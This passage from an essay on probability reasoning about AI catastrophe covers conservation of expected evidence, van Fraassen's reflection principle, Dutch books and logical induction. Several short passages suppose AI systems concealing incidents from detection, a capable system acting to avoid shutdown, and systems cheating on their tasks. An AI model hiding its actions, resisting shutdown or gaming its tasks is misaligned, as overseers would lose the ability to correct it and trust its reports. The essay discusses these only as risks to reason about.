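Her credence falls quickly because the two hazards are far apart. Alexander (2024), in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, works out a case where they are close. He is responding to commentators who argued that people who feared a world war had been proved wrong, since Russia had not started one after each new Western weapon reached Ukraine. Alexander imagines two theories, one on which every new weapon carries a 2% chance that Putin uses a tactical nuclear weapon, and one on which the chance is zero. Someone who starts evenly split and sees three weapons delivered without a nuclear response should lower their credence in the first theory only to 48.5%. Each such delivery multiplies the odds on that theory by 0.98, so it would take about 109 of them to bring its probability down to 10%.

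In some cases a safe round should increase the fear of the next one. Alexander describes a patient taking an experimental drug. The doctor warns him that 100 mg might be unsafe, then says the same about higher doses. The patient survives 100, 250 and 500 mg, decides that the doctor is a fraud, and dies after taking 1,000 mg. To put numbers on a case like this, suppose the doctor knows only that one of ten doses will be the first fatal one, each equally likely. At the start, she gives the sixth dose a 10% chance of being the first fatal one. That chance rises to 20% if the patient survives the first five doses, which has a 50% chance of happening, and drops to zero if he doesn't.

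Alexander thinks AI is like the drug. He says that opponents of a California AI safety bill mocked safety advocates for worrying about models of one size, then about models ten times larger, and being wrong each time. He would be surprised if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500, so he thinks the only question is when it will become dangerous. A model turning out to be safe therefore doesn't refute someone who said it might be dangerous.

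He contrasts this with the character Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. That risk has no reason to climb towards certainty from one election to the next. Suppose someone gives equal weight to Penny's estimate of 90% each time and their own estimate of almost zero. Their combined estimate starts at about 45%, and should fall to 0.09% after three Republican terms without a dictatorship. If Penny had claimed only 2%, it should barely have changed.

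The drug comparison fits catastrophe itself less well than it fits Alexander's examples of danger. Someone can be sure that AI will one day be able to do great damage and still doubt that misaligned AI will ever destroy humanity. For that person, each more powerful model that causes no disaster is some evidence that the doubt is justified. That evidence is very weak if worried forecasters gave the model a 2% chance of causing disaster, but substantial if they gave it 50%.

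### Warnings that nobody sees

In a quiet year, the observer hears of no incident, though one may have happened. Demski points out that conservation of expected evidence balances observing something against not observing it, which is different from observing that it is false. One of his examples is checking whether he is awake. He can look around and consider the question carefully only when he is awake, so the check never comes back negative. It is still a good check, because the alternative to passing it is not carrying it out.

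Suppose the observer with the 10% credence realises that people would detect only half of all incidents, whether or not a catastrophe is coming. She now expects to hear of a warning in 40% of catastrophic futures and 10% of the others. Hearing of one would still raise her credence to 31%, because she is still four times as likely to hear of one if a catastrophe is coming. But a decade without hearing of one would lower it only to 6.9%, instead of the earlier 2.7%.

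If dangerous AI systems hide what they do, detection may be worse in catastrophic futures than in others. Suppose people detect a quarter of the incidents in catastrophic futures and half of those in the others. A decade with no reported incidents then barely lowers her credence, leaving it at 9%. A reported incident also changes her credence less, raising it only to 18%. If she gives silence less weight because systems hide incidents, she must also give a reported incident less weight.

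The public also hears about AI incidents from people who look for them. Demski once thought he should ignore arguments from anyone who picked evidence to suit a conclusion. He now thinks a listener should estimate how convincing the case would probably look given that selection, then update on how the actual case compares. So a new collection of alarming AI behaviour can reasonably leave someone less worried, if they expected a determined search to find worse.

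### Predictable only in hindsight

A series of changes can look predictable to someone who knows how things turned out, even if nobody could have predicted it at the time. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and a woman who doesn't know this starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely. She gives the first toss a 50% chance of heads, and thinks it is equally likely to raise her forecast for the next toss to 67% or lower it to 33%. Those average 50%, so she can't foresee any drift in her forecast. Someone who knows the bias expects her forecast to average 60% after one toss and 75% after ten.

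In *Learning About the Long Run* (2021), the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson studied this effect in professional forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. Between 1981 and 2019, forecasts made a year ahead were too high by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The errors tended to repeat, and forecasters tended to revise their figures too little. Economists have often taken such patterns as proof of irrationality, but Farmer and colleagues point out that the usual tests assume forecasters already know the true model of the economy.

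Farmer and colleagues built simulated forecasters who update by Bayes' rule and do not know how persistent changes in interest rates are. These forecasters started in 1951 expecting rates to settle back fairly quickly, which was reasonable after a long history of stable rates. When given the real data, they made the same kinds of error as the professionals. To check the explanation, Farmer and colleagues also generated 500 artificial histories in which they knew the true persistence. Forecasters who began by underestimating persistence reproduced the errors, those who overestimated it made the opposite errors, and those whose beliefs were centred on the truth made almost none on average. The first group learned so slowly that after nearly 70 years their estimates were still well short of the true value. Yet at every point they expected their future forecasts to be free of such errors, and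 they could not have used their past errors to do better.

This shows that rational forecasters could have produced the pattern, but not that the real ones were rational. Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the errors, then argued that those beliefs were sensible for 1951. Their explanation also applies only to things that are hard to learn. They find that people should quickly learn patterns that repeat often, such as the seasons.

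In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Basil Halperin cited this work to argue that "predictably updating" need not be irrational. He is right if the updates are predictable only in hindsight. People who kept underestimating AI progress, and raised their estimates after each new model, may have been learning about a slow trend as well as anyone could have. But his argument does not cover the people Carlsmith had in mind, who had forecast the better model themselves and became more worried when it arrived.

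## Why should belief today answer to belief tomorrow?

Conservation of expected evidence constrains what an observer believes today, including P(H|E), the probability she now gives to catastrophe if the warning comes. Her actual reaction to the warning is a future event, which she can forecast just as she might forecast that she will cry at a wedding. The probability she expects to assign after the warning may differ from P(H|E).

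Carlsmith's person with the 18% credence has this problem. Their credence is the correct average of 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart, which they think is 80% likely, and 10% if it isn't. Suppose they also know that a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise their credence to 50%. This belief about their own psychology is consistent with the laws of probability. They might, for example, expect to panic. Calling them inconsistent requires a further premise that ties present beliefs to the beliefs a person expects to have.

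### The reflection principle

Van Fraassen proposed such a premise in "Belief and the Will". His reflection principle concerns what a person should believe on the supposition that they will later hold some particular credence. If Cr0 stands for their credences now and Cr1 for their credences later, the principle is

Cr0(H | Cr1(H) = r) = r

A person who supposes that they will later give H a probability of r should, under that supposition, give it a probability of r now. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) describes people who obey this rule as treating their future selves as experts. Their present credence is the average of the later credences they think possible, weighted by probability, so if they are certain what they will later believe, they believe it already. For the person who foresees their own alarm, that average is 42%, even though their present P(H|E) is 20%.

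Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Carlsmith's essay contains a simple version, in which a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe (he sets aside the problem of collecting). Someone asks the person with the 18% credence to agree now to sell such a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. They expect to value the ticket at $20 in that case, so they accept. When GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, they become frightened and have to sell for $30 a ticket they now value at $50.

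So far the seller has only made a bad bargain. Two more steps, which follow the pattern of the bets Briggs sets out, turn it into a certain loss. After the sale, the buyer offers the ticket back for $50, which the frightened seller thinks is fair. The seller buys it and has lost $20 whether or not a catastrophe ever comes. The buyer also offers a side bet at the start, in case GPT-6 disappoints and no sale takes place. It pays the seller $4 if GPT-6 is scary smart and costs them $16 if it isn't, which is fair for someone who is 80% confident that it will be.

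| | GPT-6 is scary smart | GPT-6 is not scary smart |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the ticket, then buy it back | −$20 | $0 |
| Side bet | +$4 | −$16 |
| Total | −$16 | −$16 |

The buyer doesn't need inside information about AI. They only need to know that the seller will become frightened, which the seller also knows.

### Drugs, dinners and Shangri-La

The argument works equally well against people who are being sensible. Briggs sorts the known counterexamples to the reflection principle into six types. One, from the philosopher David Christensen, involves an imaginary drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Under the reflection principle, someone who is sure they are about to take LSQ should already be 99% confident that they can fly, which is absurd, because taking the drug is no evidence that they can. Yet a bookmaker could buy tickets from them today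 that pay out if they fly, at a low price, and sell the tickets back at a high price tonight. Most people would respond by leaving their wallet with a friend rather than by starting to believe they can fly.

Forgetting causes similar trouble. In William Talbott's example, a man is eating spaghetti. He expects to forget this meal and remember only that he eats spaghetti at 10% of his dinners. His later credence that he ate spaghetti tonight will therefore be 10%, but his credence now should be much higher because he can see the plate in front of him.

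Frank Arntzenius devised a case in which the traveller forgets nothing. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether she goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with false memories of the mountains when she arrives. She is now on the mountain path, so she knows how the coin landed. When she arrives, her memories will be genuine, but she won't be able to tell them from false ones, and her credence that she came by the mountains will fall to 50%. She can foresee this drop, but it gives her no reason to doubt now that she is on the mountain path.

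Carlsmith's own counterexample is the closest to the AI case. A person who is afraid of flying knows that once they are on the plane, they will think a crash much more likely than they do now. Carlsmith agrees that they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance.

In his reply to the critics, van Fraassen (1995) compared most of their examples to Ulysses, who foresaw that he would not be himself when he heard the Sirens. He also defended his position without the betting argument. According to Briggs, he argued that anyone committed to conditionalization is also committed to reflection, and Jonathan Weisberg later found the gap in that argument. A person who will in fact update perfectly may still doubt that they will, and the reflection principle is about what they expect of themselves.

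The betting argument was harder to give up, because philosophers use nearly the same bets to defend conditionalization. If the bets prove nothing about reflection, they may prove nothing about how to update on evidence either. Christensen was willing to accept that, since he thinks a person's beliefs at two different times no more have to agree than two people's beliefs do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could plan or reason over time if their later self were a stranger, and proposes that the bets can expose either incoherence or self-doubt. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because those beliefs cannot both be true. Someone who believes that he holds such a pair of beliefs is only doubting himself, and he may have good evidence for it. Violating conditionalization is incoherent, while expecting to be drugged is self-doubt.

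Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that, unless people are assumed to be infallible in certain respects, someone can conditionalize, violate reflection and still face no sure loss. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, trace the disagreement over sure loss to whether people who are uncertain of their own credences can be known to act reliably on them. Such uncertainty is common where AI is concerned. Someone may say 10% when asked and live as if the figure were zero, and it isn't obvious which figure a bookmaker should take as their credence.

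### Deferring to a better-informed self

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) explains what the counterexamples have in common by comparing a person's future self to a weather forecaster. Someone who adopts the forecaster's probability of rain defers both to her information and to her judgement about what it means, and either can be faulty. She may have excellent data but be too drunk to interpret it well, or she may be sober but give rain a 5% chance because she doesn't know that her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds.

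The listener in the second case shouldn't ignore her. He should ask what she would say if she knew about the clouds. Elga calls this treating someone as a guru, and recommends it towards one's future self:

Cr0(H | I will later have credences Cr1) = Cr1(H | X)

Here X is whatever the person knows now but will no longer know by then. The man with the spaghetti should believe what his later self would believe if reminded of the meal, so he can keep believing what he sees.

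The same repair is useful for warnings. Suppose an observer gave a serious AI incident a 90% chance but has forgotten this forecast by the time it happens. The incident may feel like a shock and push her credence in catastrophe far above the 5.6% implied by her earlier probabilities. Beforehand, she should defer only to what she would later think if reminded of the forecast. She can also write the forecast down so that she has it when the incident happens.

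Drunkenness, LSQ and the fear of flying are failures of judgement, and Briggs handles such cases more exactly by qualifying the reflection principle. A person must obey the principle if they are certain that they will conditionalize on whatever they learn and that what they learn will be true. With some idealizing assumptions, such as that they know their own credences, this qualified principle follows from the laws of probability alone. For someone who meets the conditions, the forecast of their own reaction must equal their present P(H|E), so the argument for updating early holds.

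Hardly anyone is certain of either thing, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

Cr0(H | Cr1(H) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the person expects a later credence of r to overshoot what their evidence would then support. In Patrick Maher's example, a listener is 90% sure that a magician, Persi, knows how a fair coin landed, but also knows that Persi is so eloquent that he will leave the listener completely convinced either way. If Persi says heads, the coin landed heads 95% of the time (the 90% in which he knows, plus half of the 10% in which he is guessing). The listener's later credence will be 100%, so D is 5 points, and the listener should now give heads a 95% chance on the supposition that Persi will convince them of it.

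The same subtraction works for Carlsmith's person with the 18% credence. Say they expect to reach 50% if GPT-6 is scary smart, and they think it equally likely that the evidence will then justify 50% or only 20%. The justified credence averages 35%, so D is 15 points. Their credence today should be 80% of 35% plus 20% of 10%, or 30%. This is well below the 42% that full deference would require but still well above 18%, because a foreseen panic usually still deserves some weight after the discount.

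D can also be zero for someone who reasons badly. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe Rational Joe, who makes mistakes in weighing evidence but expects to overestimate as often and as much as he underestimates. Because he expects these errors to cancel, he obeys reflection without thinking himself reliable. So anyone who claims an exception to the principle because people react badly to dramatic events must also show that they react badly in a known direction.

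The qualified principle still requires some uncomfortable updates. In an example adapted from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt such discoveries within three months, with good reason. Bovens's intuition is that she should stand by the hypothesis until contrary evidence arrives. Briggs disagrees: if she expects her later doubts to rest on true evidence and good reasoning, she should lower her confidence now. Similarly, someone who dismisses AI risk but thinks that most people who study it carefully end up justifiably worried should become more concerned now, before studying it. A worried person who thinks careful study usually gives people good reason to worry less should likewise become less worried now.

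The last of the six types shows how much depends on the word "justifiably". An agnostic is considering enrolling at William James University, where she expects the professors' company to make her believe in God. Briggs notes that she might see this as the corruption of her standards, as an education in a kind of evidence she had overlooked, or as some of each. The principle applies to her only if she sees it as an education. People who expect to become more worried about AI after joining a safety organisation, or less worried after joining an AI company, are in the same position. So is anyone who expects to get caught up in other people's alarm after an incident.

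Elga doesn't offer a general way to decide how far to trust an adviser, and calls the question huge, difficult and specific to each subject. People who trust a forecaster about snow would stop trusting her if she announced that it will rain eggplants. Someone may likewise defer to a future self who reports 30% but not to one who reports 99.99%.

### Three ways to make foreseen alarm consistent

Carlsmith's revision of his own estimate shows what the mathematics doesn't settle. He had given a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant systems would be built, which implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they were built. He expected to be far more worried than that if it happened. He doesn't say how much more, so this example assumes he expected his estimate to be 25%.

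| | Catastrophe by 2070 | Relevant systems built | Catastrophe if they are built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent starting point | 5% | 65% | 25% |
| Raise present credence | 16% | 65% | 25% |
| Expect a calmer reaction | 5% | 65% | 8% |
| Judge the systems less likely | 5% | 20% | 25% |

In each of the last three rows, the first figure is the product of the other two, so each row is consistent. Carlsmith could also have changed all three figures a little, but he chose to raise his present credence and more than doubled it. If he kept the 65%, his credence for a world in which the systems exist rose above 15%.

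Each choice needs its own reasons. The probability that someone will build the systems depends on factors such as computing power, money and the pace of research. An estimate of 65% isn't too high just because it would lead to an uncomfortable conclusion. People who forecast fast progress, then find that this commits them to more worry than they feel, can't consistently lower the forecast just to avoid the extra worry.

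The calmer reaction is harder to choose than it looks, because the choice is partly a prediction about oneself. A person can decide today that 8% would be the right response and still know that they will be at 25% when the time comes. They then have to treat the extra 17 points as a distortion, like the nervous flyer's. This position is coherent (in Briggs's terms it is self-doubt), but it commits them to staying at 8% when the systems arrive and the fear comes, unless something they hadn't expected justifies more. That will be hard, because 25% will then seem sensible to them.

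The person with the 18% credence can't restore consistency by expecting more reassurance if GPT-6 disappoints. An 80% chance of ending at 50% contributes 40 percentage points to their expected future credence, so the average would stay above 18% even if their credence fell to zero in the remaining cases.

### Which self to trust?

Carlsmith trusts his later self more than his present one, though he calls this a judgement call, because his later self will have much more data, having lived through what his present self can only guess at. He also thinks that with some subjects, people need to realize a fact as well as believe it. A journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but Carlsmith trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty is. Young men have gone to war knowing, if asked, that the trenches would be unpleasant and that friends would die, and have come back with a very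 different idea of war. Everyone knows that they will die, and being calm about it isn't evidence against it, yet people still learn something when a doctor shows them the scan.

Carlsmith thinks he was often calm about AI because his gut feelings didn't reflect what he already knew. For years he couldn't picture a conversation with an intelligent machine, though he had used Siri and only had to imagine it cleverer. In 2023, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town resembling the computer game The Sims, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw the paper, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. A friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming, and he had not doubted it, so he concludes that his gut feeling had not reflected this information. Katja Grace similarly says that abstractness is a fact about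 a person's mind, giving the example that the Second World War was abstract in 1935.

The simulation example can also be read the other way. If Carlsmith had fully expected such a paper, it gave him almost no new evidence, and a charming picture moved him anyway. That might mean he had previously felt too little, or equally that pictures influence him too much. The second possibility is the worry behind Scott Alexander's advice about dramatic events, and behind the usual complaint that people who fear AI are just fearful people. The feeling can't settle which reading is right, because it would be the same in both cases.

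Psychologists have studied a related difference between learning about a risk from a description and learning about it from experience. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered people a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Some participants read these odds, while others had to learn them by pressing buttons on a screen to see sample outcomes for as long as they liked. Nearly two thirds of the readers took the certain loss, compared with a little over a quarter of the samplers. Most samplers stopped after about 15 draws across both options. Someone who draws seven times from the risky option has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32-point loss.

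Elke Weber, one of the psychologists behind that experiment, applied the contrast to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), when most people knew climate change only from descriptions. She argued that people who rely on experience usually worry less about unlikely disasters than the odds warrant, but worry too much just after one has happened.

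If that pattern holds for AI, both sides of the dispute are partly right. People are probably too calm before they have ever lived through a serious incident and too alarmed just after one. In Carlsmith's illustrative case, the right figure for a world with the relevant systems would then lie between 8% and 25%. If he thought his later fear would overshoot by 7 points, he should use 18%, which makes his credence today about 12%.

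But the samplers in the experiments could have learned the true odds by pressing the buttons more often, while nobody can learn the odds of an existential catastrophe from repeated experience. Everyone alive has lived through zero existential catastrophes, and that would be true whether the risk ahead was large or small. So a calm gut feeling about extinction is very weak evidence about the risk. Alarm after a vivid incident may not be much better evidence, if the same incident would have been just as alarming in a world where AI is safe. Thinking carefully about how the incident happened can provide evidence about the risk that the feeling doesn't.

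Carlsmith thinks his earlier self should defer to his later self's reaction to meeting a powerful AI, whether he finds the AI more or less frightening than he expected. People who promise to defer to their future fear but would dismiss future calm as complacency are not following any version of the reflection principle.

He admits that people also get used to things quickly. A machine that does something once thought terrifying can seem harmless simply because it arrived on an ordinary day and everyday life didn't change. This limits what people can learn from their own record. Someone who was alarmed by GPT-4 in 2023 and calm about it a few months later might conclude that their next alarm will be an overreaction too. To judge that, they would need to know whether they calmed down because they had found a mistake in their reasons for worrying or because they had stopped thinking about them.

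## Does the rule bind people who cannot think everything through?

People can become calmer or more alarmed about AI by working through an argument, without learning anything new about the world. Conservation of expected evidence does not allow for such changes, because it follows from the laws of probability. One of those laws, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Anyone who obeys it has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

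Real people fall far short of perfect Bayesian reasoning. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, it is a 7 as a matter of logic, so every true statement implies that it is a 7, including "1 + 1 = 2". The laws of probability require a person to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of any statement that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, while a sensible person who hasn't calculated it would put the probability at 10%.

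Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish not having thought something through from ignorance about the world. Someone may know which program a computer is running and still be unsure of its output. If the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, they have to look at the coin. If they haven't worked out what the program does, they can find out by thinking.

### When a warning makes someone think

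The observer who was 90% sure of a serious AI incident should raise her credence in catastrophe only from 5% to about 5.4% when it happens. If she raises it to 20% instead, she may have overreacted, or she may not really have expected the incident. But she may also have learned something by thinking.

Suppose she had long believed that companies would train AI systems to pursue goals over long periods, and that a system can't reach its goals once someone switches it off. She had never asked what a very capable system might therefore do to stay on. The incident made her ask, and most of her extra worry came from the answer. In that case her forecast of the incident was sound, and her 20% may be too. Her mistake was the 5%, which left out a consequence of her own beliefs.

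Carlsmith was similarly surprised by AI systems that he had, in a sense, already expected. Trevor Levin, who discussed this with him, suggested the phrase "noticing your non-confusion".

Statisticians and philosophers raised this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. I. J. Good recognised it in 1950, and later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought alone, as a chess player's confidence in a move does while she calculates. In his 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, the philosopher Ian Hacking considered someone who must bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, they would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed requiring certainty only about logical truths that a person knows to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues object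 that this doesn't settle what probability to give a claim that someone suspects is true but hasn't proved.

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour described a related puzzle, the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. When Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the shift, physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But they were already certain of the shift, so P(E) was 1, which makes P(H|E) equal to P(H). By this calculation, the shift could not support any theory, just as a warning that someone was certain to see can't change their credence.

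Physicists learned from Einstein that the theory implied the shift, which is a logical fact. Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey both suggested in 1983 that solving the problem of logical omniscience would also help with the problem of old evidence. Old evidence can matter in the same way for AI. Someone may have known for years that AI systems find ways to cheat on their tasks, but see only after the attack on Hugging Face what this suggests about more powerful systems.

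Nobody could use Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity before Einstein had thought of the theory, whereas the main arguments about misaligned AI have been in print for years. People with limited time have a good excuse for not having worked through those arguments yet, but a weaker one for planning to do so only after an incident.

### Forecasting one's own thinking

One reply on behalf of the rule is that people can forecast what they will conclude, just as they can forecast an incident. Suppose the observer knows of an argument for worrying that she has never worked through. She thinks there is a 40% chance that its conclusion follows from things she already believes. If it does, she expects to be at 20%, and if it doesn't, at 4%. Her credence now should be

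0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 4% = 10.4%

She should hold this figure before reading the argument. She also can't dismiss a sound argument because its author was looking only for reasons to worry. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* makes this point about mathematics, where a proof is still valid even if the person who found it would never have tried to prove the opposite.

The original derivation doesn't support this, though it seems sensible. Whether a conclusion follows from certain premises is a question of logic, so the laws of probability allow only 0% or 100%. Her 40% breaks those laws. The theorem is about people who obey them, so it doesn't show that she should average using that 40%.

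### Logical induction

Garrabrant and his colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the strongest argument that something like the rule still holds. They describe an idealised but limited reasoner called a logical inductor.

1. Each day the reasoner assigns probabilities to claims in a formal language, such as statements about arithmetic or about what a program will output. It treats each probability as a price. If it gives a claim 50%, it will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.
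2. Meanwhile a slow, reliable process proves theorems and adds them to a public list.
3. Computer programs called traders look at the history of prices and place orders. A trader can compute for longer each day, but its computing time may grow only at a moderate (polynomial) rate.
4. A trader exploits the reasoner if there is a fixed limit to what the trader could lose and no limit to what it could gain.
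5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

For example, a reasoner that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would not be a logical inductor. A trader could buy one ticket a day. Once the theorem was on the list of proved theorems, the trader would gain 50 cents every day, having risked only what it had spent before then.

This is a weaker version of the Dutch book test, in which a bookmaker can take money from anyone who doesn't know some logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so only an omniscient reasoner is safe. A logical inductor only has to be safe from strategies that a reasonably fast program could find. A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), summarises the test as ruling out any such strategy "with finite risk tolerance that earns unbounded profits".

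Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and give an algorithm for building one. The algorithm gives each trader a budget and combines them all into one large trader, with less weight on traders further down the list. It then sets the day's prices so that the large trader can make almost no profit. Suitable prices always exist because each trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change.

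The resulting reasoner is often right long before it has a proof. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on each new input. Perhaps nobody can prove the general pattern in its outputs, and checking the thousandth case may take centuries. The logical inductor eventually learns the pattern, then assigns a probability close to 100% that each new output will be 0, 1 or 2, without waiting for the program to finish. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, it settles on a probability of about 10% that a distant digit is a 7.

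### No expected net update

Among their results is a theorem called "no expected net update". Take a list of claims, one for each day, that a program can write down quickly. Let φₙ be the claim for day n, Pₙ the reasoner's probabilities on day n, and Eₙ its expected values on that day. Let f(n) be some later day. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

The left side is the reasoner's probability today, and the right side is the probability it expects to have on the later day. The sign ≈ means the gap between them shrinks to zero as n grows. A companion theorem, "expected future expectations", extends this from probabilities to estimates of any quantity between 0 and 1. The reasoner here changes its mind by thinking for longer as well as by seeing new theorems. So once it has learned how its own estimates behave, it does not hold a low estimate today while expecting a high one tomorrow.

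"Logical Induction" also proves a limited version of van Fraassen's reflection principle. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a claim a probability above 95%, it gives the claim at least 95% under that supposition. There are exceptions for paradoxical claims, such as "on the later day, the inductor will give this claim a probability below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, the claim is false, so the inductor should not defer to that probability.

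In principle, these theorems answer the objection. Not having thought everything through is not, by itself, a reason to expect to become more worried on average. People who can already see which way further thought will move their beliefs should move them part of the way now.

### Why the theorems set no deadline

The theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit, so they don't show how close anyone is to this ideal today. A trader can make only a limited profit in a limited number of days, so a reasoner could post absurd prices for its first thousand days and still pass the test. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of odd early prices in which a reasoner, on day 17, might give one claim a probability of 1% and give 12% to that claim and a second claim both being true. The probability of the second claim given the first would then be 1,200%, so they cap such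 figures at 100%.

There is also no general way to calculate how long the reasoner will take to improve. Suppose a program could work out, for every claim, a date by which the claim's price would be above 99% if it were provable. The program could run the reasoner until that date and check the price. By repeating this with increasingly strict thresholds while also searching for a proof, it could decide whether any given claim is provable, which logicians have shown no program can do.

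A reasoner can also pass the test despite a mistake on any single question. If its credence in catastrophe climbed from 5% to 95% over ten years, and it could have foreseen every step, a trader could gain 90 cents on each ticket, but the reasoner would still pass because that profit is limited. It would fail if it kept reacting late in the same direction on one claim after another, because a trader could profit from the habit repeatedly. A person who has been slow to react to several foreseeable developments, in AI or elsewhere, has some evidence of such a habit.

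A claim about what AI will do to humanity isn't a theorem of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that their method could also handle observations, such as webcam images, but leave that for later work. They call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It finds patterns by trying every possible method and has no way to decide what is worth thinking about, which an observer with one evening to think about AI risk has to do.

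### Credences that keep changing

Many people who think about AI risk, including Carlsmith, find that their worry rises and falls without any news to explain it. By the 1/x rule, they should have given ten round trips between 20% and 30% a chance of less than 0.5% in advance. For a hundred round trips, about two a week for a year, the chance should have been less than one in 10^23. A reader of Carlsmith's essay worked out the first figure and concluded that a proper Bayesian can't expect to spend the next year alternating between two moods. He added that he didn't know of an obvious correction that people in this position should force on themselves.

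A logical inductor's prices can't keep swinging forever either. A trader could buy a ticket each time the price fell to 20 cents and sell it each time the price rose to 30, making 10 cents per swing while never holding more than one ticket. But the test permits ten such swings, since they would earn the trader only a dollar.

Katja Grace gave Carlsmith the idea that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at a time. To see how this could produce such swings, suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts from odds of 1 to 4 on catastrophe. She knows four independent considerations, two alarming ones that each double the odds and two reassuring ones that each halve them. She can think about only two at a time, and which two varies from day to day.

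| Considerations in mind | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Both alarming ones | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One of each | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Both reassuring ones | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| All four | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Her credence swings between 6% and 50% even though her evidence never changes. Carlsmith wonders whether the average of a person's estimates over time should still obey the rule. Here the average is a reasonable guide. If every pair is equally likely to come to mind, it is about 23%, close to the 20% she would reach by considering all four.

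But suppose all four considerations are alarming. Whichever two she thinks of, her credence is 50%, so it never changes. If she considered all four together, her odds would be 4 to 1, a credence of 80%. Neither averaging her credences over time nor holding a steady opinion would correct the 50%. She would do better to write the considerations on one page and combine them once.

Some reported numbers aren't worth even this much effort. In Carlsmith's dialogue about a potato becoming president, the questioner applies the 1/x rule correctly, but to a number the other person gave only after a promise that any number would do. Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to imagine that this person had also planned a response to everything the questioner might say next.

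Carlsmith considers debates about the rough probability of an AI catastrophe very different, and worth having. Still, an estimate from someone who has never thought about AI may be closer to the potato figure than to a forecast. Carlsmith could at least check his own 5% against his other estimates. Someone with no reasoning behind their number has nothing to compare it with, and we learn very little about either number if it turns out to be inconsistent with a later one.

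### Imagining the warning

Nobody has time to make all their credences consistent, but anyone can check a single warning in a few minutes. They write down their present credence in catastrophe and the probability they assign to the warning. They imagine the warning in as much detail as they can and note how probable catastrophe seems in that situation. They multiply that figure by the probability of the warning and compare the result with their present credence.

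Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 3% and the probability of a serious AI incident within ten years at 60%. They imagine reading the investigators' report after such an incident and decide they would then put catastrophe at 15%. Since 60% of 15% is 9%, their present estimate should be at least 9%, unless they change one of the other two estimates. They don't need to work out what they would think after ten years without an incident, because that could only add to the 9%.

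People who cannot think everything through should write down their current estimate before multiplying, since they could easily adjust it afterwards without noticing. The multiplication is hard to distort. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the example of someone who badly wants 8 + 8 to be 12. They might avoid doing the sum, but if they do it, wanting 12 is unlikely to change their answer.

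The check should also include good news. Carlsmith remembers overhearing a worried researcher say in passing in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That policy breaks the balance between possible rises and falls in his level of concern.

The same exercise works for other questions about AI. Carlsmith expects future systems to have charming human faces and to argue for their own sentience as well as a person could. Someone who also expects this, and thinks it would greatly change their mind about whether AI systems can feel, should decide now whether that change would be justified.

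The check's main weakness is that it relies on imagination. Carlsmith once dreamed that he was at the launch of a new AI system, which immediately wrote everyone in the room a message showing impossibly detailed knowledge of them. He read his and thought that it was just as people had said it would be. He would have agreed while awake that superintelligence would be terrifying, but he felt the terror only in the dream. A brief, abstract attempt to picture an incident will probably understate the reaction, so a result that shows no problem is weaker evidence than one that does. The check also doesn't establish whether the reaction should be trusted, and it can't cover a warning that nobody has thought of.

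### Changing a bad number

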